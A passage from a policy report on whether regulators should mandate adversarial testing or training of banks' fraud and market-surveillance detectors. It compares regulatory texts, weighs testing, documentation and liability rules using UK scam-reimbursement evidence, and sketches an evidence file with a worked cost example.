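| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | No | Yes, as machine-learning models | No, but describes attacks that testers can use | Yes, as a promising defence with costs |
| MAS information paper, 2024 | No | Yes | No, but reports that some banks do it | Not among its robustness tests |
| MAS guidelines, 2026 | Not law, but can affect the MAS's view of a firm | Yes | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
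| FSB sound practices, 2026 | No | Yes | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| FCA good practice, 2026 | Adds no new rules | Yes, if they use AI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Reserve Bank of India committee, 2025 | No | Yes | Recommends red teaming | Not confirmed |
| CFTC Regulation 38.156 | Yes | Exchange surveillance | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 for Annex III systems | Few fraud detectors, but most consumer credit scoring | Not by name; requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" | No |
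| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Yes | Yes, as computer systems | No, only security and resilience tests | No |
| EU market-abuse rules | Yes | Trade surveillance | No | No |
| EU payment rules | Yes | Payment monitoring | No | No |

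## Whether adversarial robustness should be mandatory

No regulator, legislator or industry group appears to have proposed legally requiring financial firms to train their detectors adversarially. Existing proposals are about testing, and most cover AI in finance generally, with no special rule for detectors.

### Proposals and opposition

The official text that comes closest is the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the June consultation draft of the practices described in the previous section. Its list of possible monitoring steps includes having staff try to "break" a model. It also refers firms to NIST's taxonomy of attacks, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the non-profit OWASP's list of the ten main machine-learning security problems. The FSB calls its practices a menu. In its example of a card-fraud detector,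 the bank runs sensitivity tests, checks for bias and watches for changes in fraudsters' behaviour, but doesn't test the detector by attacking it.

British legislators have used firmer language about market shocks set off by automated systems. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests for AI, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). QA Financial quotes the committee's report as saying that the two regulators "must conduct AI-specific stress testing". The tests would prepare firms for these shocks, but would not measure whether a fraudster can fool a detector. The law firm HFW points out that the committee cannot impose legal obligations. In April, The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* (2026) discussed a proposal for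 a common testing regime for banks' AI, which could include tests of evasion if its designers chose to add them.

Some people in the industry would welcome common tests, at least for suppliers. At a Canadian workshop in October 2025, participants could choose two ways to make firms more resilient to problems at outside suppliers. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, reports that 52% chose legislation covering AI providers, 44% chose common testing and certification, and 33% chose stronger disclosure requirements.

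Researchers have mostly addressed their recommendations to model validators rather than legislators. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* reports that attacks on credit models did more damage in volatile economic periods, and recommends testing for this during validation. Baviskar proposes a set of results that a bank's model-risk team could keep on file.

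The clearest opposition comes from the trade body GFMA, which asked the FSB to present the NIST, MITRE and OWASP material as "examples rather than expected approaches". The wording matters because Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that the voluntary practices will influence supervisors. The Institute of International Finance (IIF) argues that existing rules already regulate AI in finance strictly, and would rather see supervisors align with one another. ICI Global, which represents investment funds, wants expectations based on outcomes so that they still work as technology changes. UK Finance (2026) and the American Bankers Association also favour focusing on outcomes.

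These groups' objection to prescribed methods is not an argument against testing detectors. Recall under attack is an outcome, so a supervisor could ask for it without telling a firm how to achieve it.

### Three possible rules

A mandate could require firms to use adversarial training, to pass an adversarial test, or to document the threat they face and the defence they chose. The table shows how each rule would apply to the same three firms.

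| Firm | Use adversarial training | Pass an adversarial test | Document threat and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank with its own models | Can comply, even with a method that does harm | Can run the test, but the result depends on the protocol | Adds to existing validation work |
| Small bank with a vendor's detector | Depends entirely on the vendor | Has too few frauds for a precise result | Can describe its own controls, but needs the vendor's results |
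| Exchange | Cannot comply if it uses fixed rules | Can test fixed rules or a model on simulated manipulation | Can explain its methods to the regulator in confidence |

A large bank could satisfy a rule requiring adversarial training by using the single-step attacks used in image recognition, but such training increased thefts in one of the tests by Paladini and colleagues. A small bank cannot retrain its vendor's model, so it would have to accept the vendor's assurance that the model complies. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* describes a gap hidden by organisations' attestations, though the company sells the independent assessments that would expose such a gap. An exchange with fixed surveillance rules has no model to train and would have to buy one to comply.

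A testing rule needs a pass mark that covers false positives as well as recall under attack. It must also specify the test protocol, since FraudBench's results depended heavily on it.

Small banks also see too few frauds to measure a detector's robustness precisely. Suppose a bank handles 2 million card payments a year and 0.015% of them are fraudulent. That gives 300 frauds a year, or 75 a quarter. If the detector catches 60% of a quarter's frauds under attack, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the bank cannot tell whether it has met a 55% pass mark. The vendor could get a precise figure by pooling records from many banks, but that figure might not apply to a particular bank, because each has its own customers and may set its own threshold.

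A testing requirement suits exchanges better than a training requirement, because testers can run simulated manipulation against both fixed rules and learned models. The result would still depend on the simulator. Nandi and colleagues found that attacks developed in a calm simulated market often failed on real prices.

All three firms could comply with a documentation rule. This is its main advantage but also its weakness, because a firm could document a poor defence thoroughly and keep using it. In TechRadar's *Is the FCA underestimating the AI fraud threat?*, a technical director at the security company Trend Micro urges banks to attack their own controls but warns that this "cannot become another compliance exercise". A supervisor could reduce that risk by requiring test results and sending back inadequate files.

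### The case for a mandate

One argument for a mandate is that a firm that hardens its detector may push fraud onto other firms, as the company that deployed GAMER reported. If every firm had to harden its detector, fraudsters would have fewer easy targets. But each firm already has a reason to do so without a mandate, because a bank saves money when fraud moves to a competitor. The argument therefore supports raising standards at the weakest firms more than at the strongest.

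Fraud can also shift to payments that a rule does not cover. Britain requires payment firms to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment scams, in which criminals trick people into sending them money, but the requirement does not cover international payments. Losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Frontier Economics could not tell how much of the increase was fraud that had moved from domestic payments.

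A better argument for a mandate is that customers bear part of the losses. Before the British requirement took effect, payment firms reimbursed 54% of the money that customers lost to these scams. On average, a firm that prevented £1 million of losses would have saved £540,000 for itself and £460,000 for its customers. A firm that counts only its own savings will spend too little on detection. However, a government can correct this by making firms pay for more of the losses, without telling them how to train a model.

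Financial firms also struggle to inspect the AI they buy. The GFMA acknowledges that they often lack both information about suppliers' AI and the bargaining power to obtain it. US banks and their trade groups have told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency that a few companies dominate the market for core banking systems, according to American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked*. Independent Community Bankers of America's *Response to Consultation* accepts that reliance on a few suppliers is a risk.

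When a vendor discloses too little, the FSB draft suggests more testing before deployment, closer human oversight, or limiting the tool to less important uses. Limiting its use does little to help a small bank that bought the detector to screen every payment. Black-box testing is more useful, but the bank needs the vendor's cooperation and staff who can run the attack. Requiring vendors to disclose robustness results would address this problem more directly than requiring small banks to harden models they do not control. The GFMA supports standard disclosures by suppliers but does not want prescriptive requirements that some suppliers could not meet.

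### The case against a mandate

Opponents can fairly say that there is no agreed test. *When AI Meets Wall Street* finds that general surveys of adversarial attacks usually neglect conditions specific to finance, such as real-time decisions, the unequal costs of different errors and the need for an audit trail. The lack of an agreed test is a good reason not to set one pass mark for every firm or publish a league table, but a bank can still test successive versions of its detector against the same written threat model and report whether the results improve.

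A mandate could also cause more false alarms, as the defence designed by Paladini and colleagues did, and a supervisor who looked only at robust recall would encourage banks to accept them. Requiring firms to report false alarms beside every robust result would let supervisors see any increase. In Britain, Frontier Economics found that stronger scam controls mainly slowed higher-risk payments and did little measurable harm more widely. This is somewhat reassuring, but those controls were mostly monitoring, warnings and payment holds, so the finding is of little use for judging how many false alarms adversarial training causes.

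ICI Global's concern about changing technology is a serious objection to a training rule. If regulators had required gradient-based adversarial training in 2022, the company in the GAMER study would have had to use methods that mostly did worse than ordinary training in the attack that followed. The objection is much weaker against a testing or documentation rule, which would let a firm use GAMER, robust trees or faster retraining and show how well it worked.

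Disclosure could help criminals. A published mutability mask would show fraudsters which features the bank thinks they cannot change, and a list of residual weaknesses would help them even more. Firms can avoid this by giving the full file only to validators and supervisors. A vendor could show everything to an independent assessor and give its customers a summary. The FSB draft also encourages firms to exchange near misses and threat intelligence through secure channels, so that banks can learn from each other's tests without revealing the results to fraudsters.

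On present evidence, a duty to document the threat and the results of adversarial tests is easier to defend than either alternative. It would give buyers and supervisors information they lack, without assuming that one training method or pass mark suits everyone. The duty should apply to detectors whose failure could cause substantial losses, and vendors should supply any documentation or test results that small banks cannot produce.

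### Making firms pay for fraud

The best evidence on liability as an alternative to a mandate comes from Britain. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible scam victims up to £85,000 per claim, and the sender's and recipient's firms each pay half. A voluntary code had previously covered many large banks. The table shows roughly what a firm saves by preventing £100 of losses.

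| Firm | Before the requirement (2023) | After it, if the victim gets full reimbursement |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's firm, member of the voluntary code | £68 | £50 |
| Sender's firm, outside the code | £17 | £50 |
| Recipient's firm | Little or nothing | £50 |

The 2023 figures are averages over all these scams, including some that the new requirement would not cover. In the first 18 months of the requirement, firms returned 88% of reimbursable losses, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), so each firm's average share is nearer £44. The incentive grew most for recipients' firms and for firms outside the code, but it may have weakened for some members of the code when they act for the sender.

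Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned to evaluate the policy, found that the value of scams sent through Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21% (£73 million) lower in the policy's first year than in 2023. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five firms with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none.

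Interviews suggest that liability changed what firms did. One company outside the old code said its potential losses prompted a review led by the chief executive. It then introduced new machine-learning models and rules, held risky payments for checks and monitored incoming payments more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. The company did not list adversarial training among these measures, but a mandate would be meant to produce this kind of investment.

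The evidence that the requirement caused the fall in fraud is incomplete. The requirement applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with unusually high fraud in 2023 might also have improved anyway, because extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Frontier Economics concludes that the requirement caused at least part of the fall, while the PSR attributes the whole £73 million to it. UK Finance's figures show scam claims rising in 2025, but UK Finance counts scams when firms close the claims, and Frontier Economics thinks the rise probably reflects investment scams that took place before the requirement began.

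The net benefit is small once the calculation includes fraud that may have moved elsewhere.

| Item | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in domestic scam losses | £73 million |
| Further fall, if scams that victims report late followed the same pattern | £18 million |
| Rise in international scam losses, if the policy caused all of it | −£39 million |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | −£44 million to −£56 million |
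| Net result | −£4 million to £8 million |

Frontier Economics still thinks the true result is probably positive, because scams would have grown without the policy. The estimate also leaves out the distress that victims avoided.

Liability has an advantage over a technical mandate because it rewards whatever reduces losses. A bank gains nothing from adversarial training that fails against real fraudsters, and it has to reimburse more fraud if it retrains too slowly. Part of this incentive existed before 2024, because British firms already had to reimburse customers for payments made with stolen cards or passwords.

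Liability works less well outside payments. Traders misled by spoofing rarely know it, so they cannot claim their losses from an exchange. Liability can also strain smaller firms. At one firm in the evaluation, annual reimbursement costs rose by 2.6% of revenue. And because firms pay only after fraud succeeds, liability does not reveal weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Adversarial tests can, which is a reason to use both for payments.

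### An evidence file for a detector

A useful file would let a validator repeat the tests and an examiner judge the result without retraining the model. The next table lists what it could contain.

| Part | Contents | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker knows, validity rules, mutability mask, budget and the source of each cost | Only the developers reviewed the assumptions |
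| Tests run | Attacks, number of steps, random starts, test dates, model version and code | The team tested only the attack it had trained on |
| Clean and robust results | Recall, false-positive rate and PR-AUC with and without attack, with margins of error | It gives a success rate but no number of frauds attacked |
| Costs to customers | Extra honest payments blocked, time taken to release them and differences between customer groups | It gives only an overall average |
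| Retraining triggers | Limits that the bank set before deployment, and who must act | Every trigger depends on labels that arrive weeks late |
| Residual weaknesses | Attacks that still work, other controls against them, a responsible person and a review date | It lists none |

Baviskar recommends adding confidence intervals, the cost of errors at different thresholds and results in a format that software can read. The cost of errors is

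cost = (cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms) + (cost of a missed fraud × number missed)

This invented example shows why the file needs that figure. Of 1,000,000 payments, 2,000 are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs €100 and a false alarm costs €10. The hardened detector raises 13% more false alarms.

| Detector | False alarms | Frauds missed, clean | Frauds missed, attacked | Cost, clean | Cost, attacked |
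|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,990 | 400 | 1,200 | €89,900 | €169,900 |
| Hardened | 5,639 | 440 | 700 | €100,390 | €126,390 |

The hardened detector costs €10,490 more in quiet periods and €43,510 less under attack. It is cheaper overall only if fraudsters attack in this way more than about 19% of the time. An examiner could then ask why the bank expects attacks to be that frequent, which is more useful than asking whether it used adversarial training.

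The examiner should also check the arithmetic. Baviskar's formula for the best threshold divides the cost of a missed fraud by the combined cost of a missed fraud and a false alarm, which would be 100/110 here. A bank that followed it would flag a payment only if the probability of fraud exceeded 91%. The numerator should be the cost of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9%.

Some good retraining triggers need no labels. A bank could rerun its attack on each new version of the detector, watch for a sudden cluster of payments scoring just below the blocking threshold, or review its assumptions when the market price of old accounts falls. Under the FSB draft, firms should preferably set performance thresholds before they see the results, which also makes it harder for a bank to explain away a bad month.

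A small bank's vendor would write most of the threat model and supply the test results. The bank would add its own threshold, the false alarms on its customers' payments and the checks it makes on payments that the detector approves. An exchange would replace fraud recall with the share of simulated manipulation that its detector catches, and report false alarms for market makers separately.
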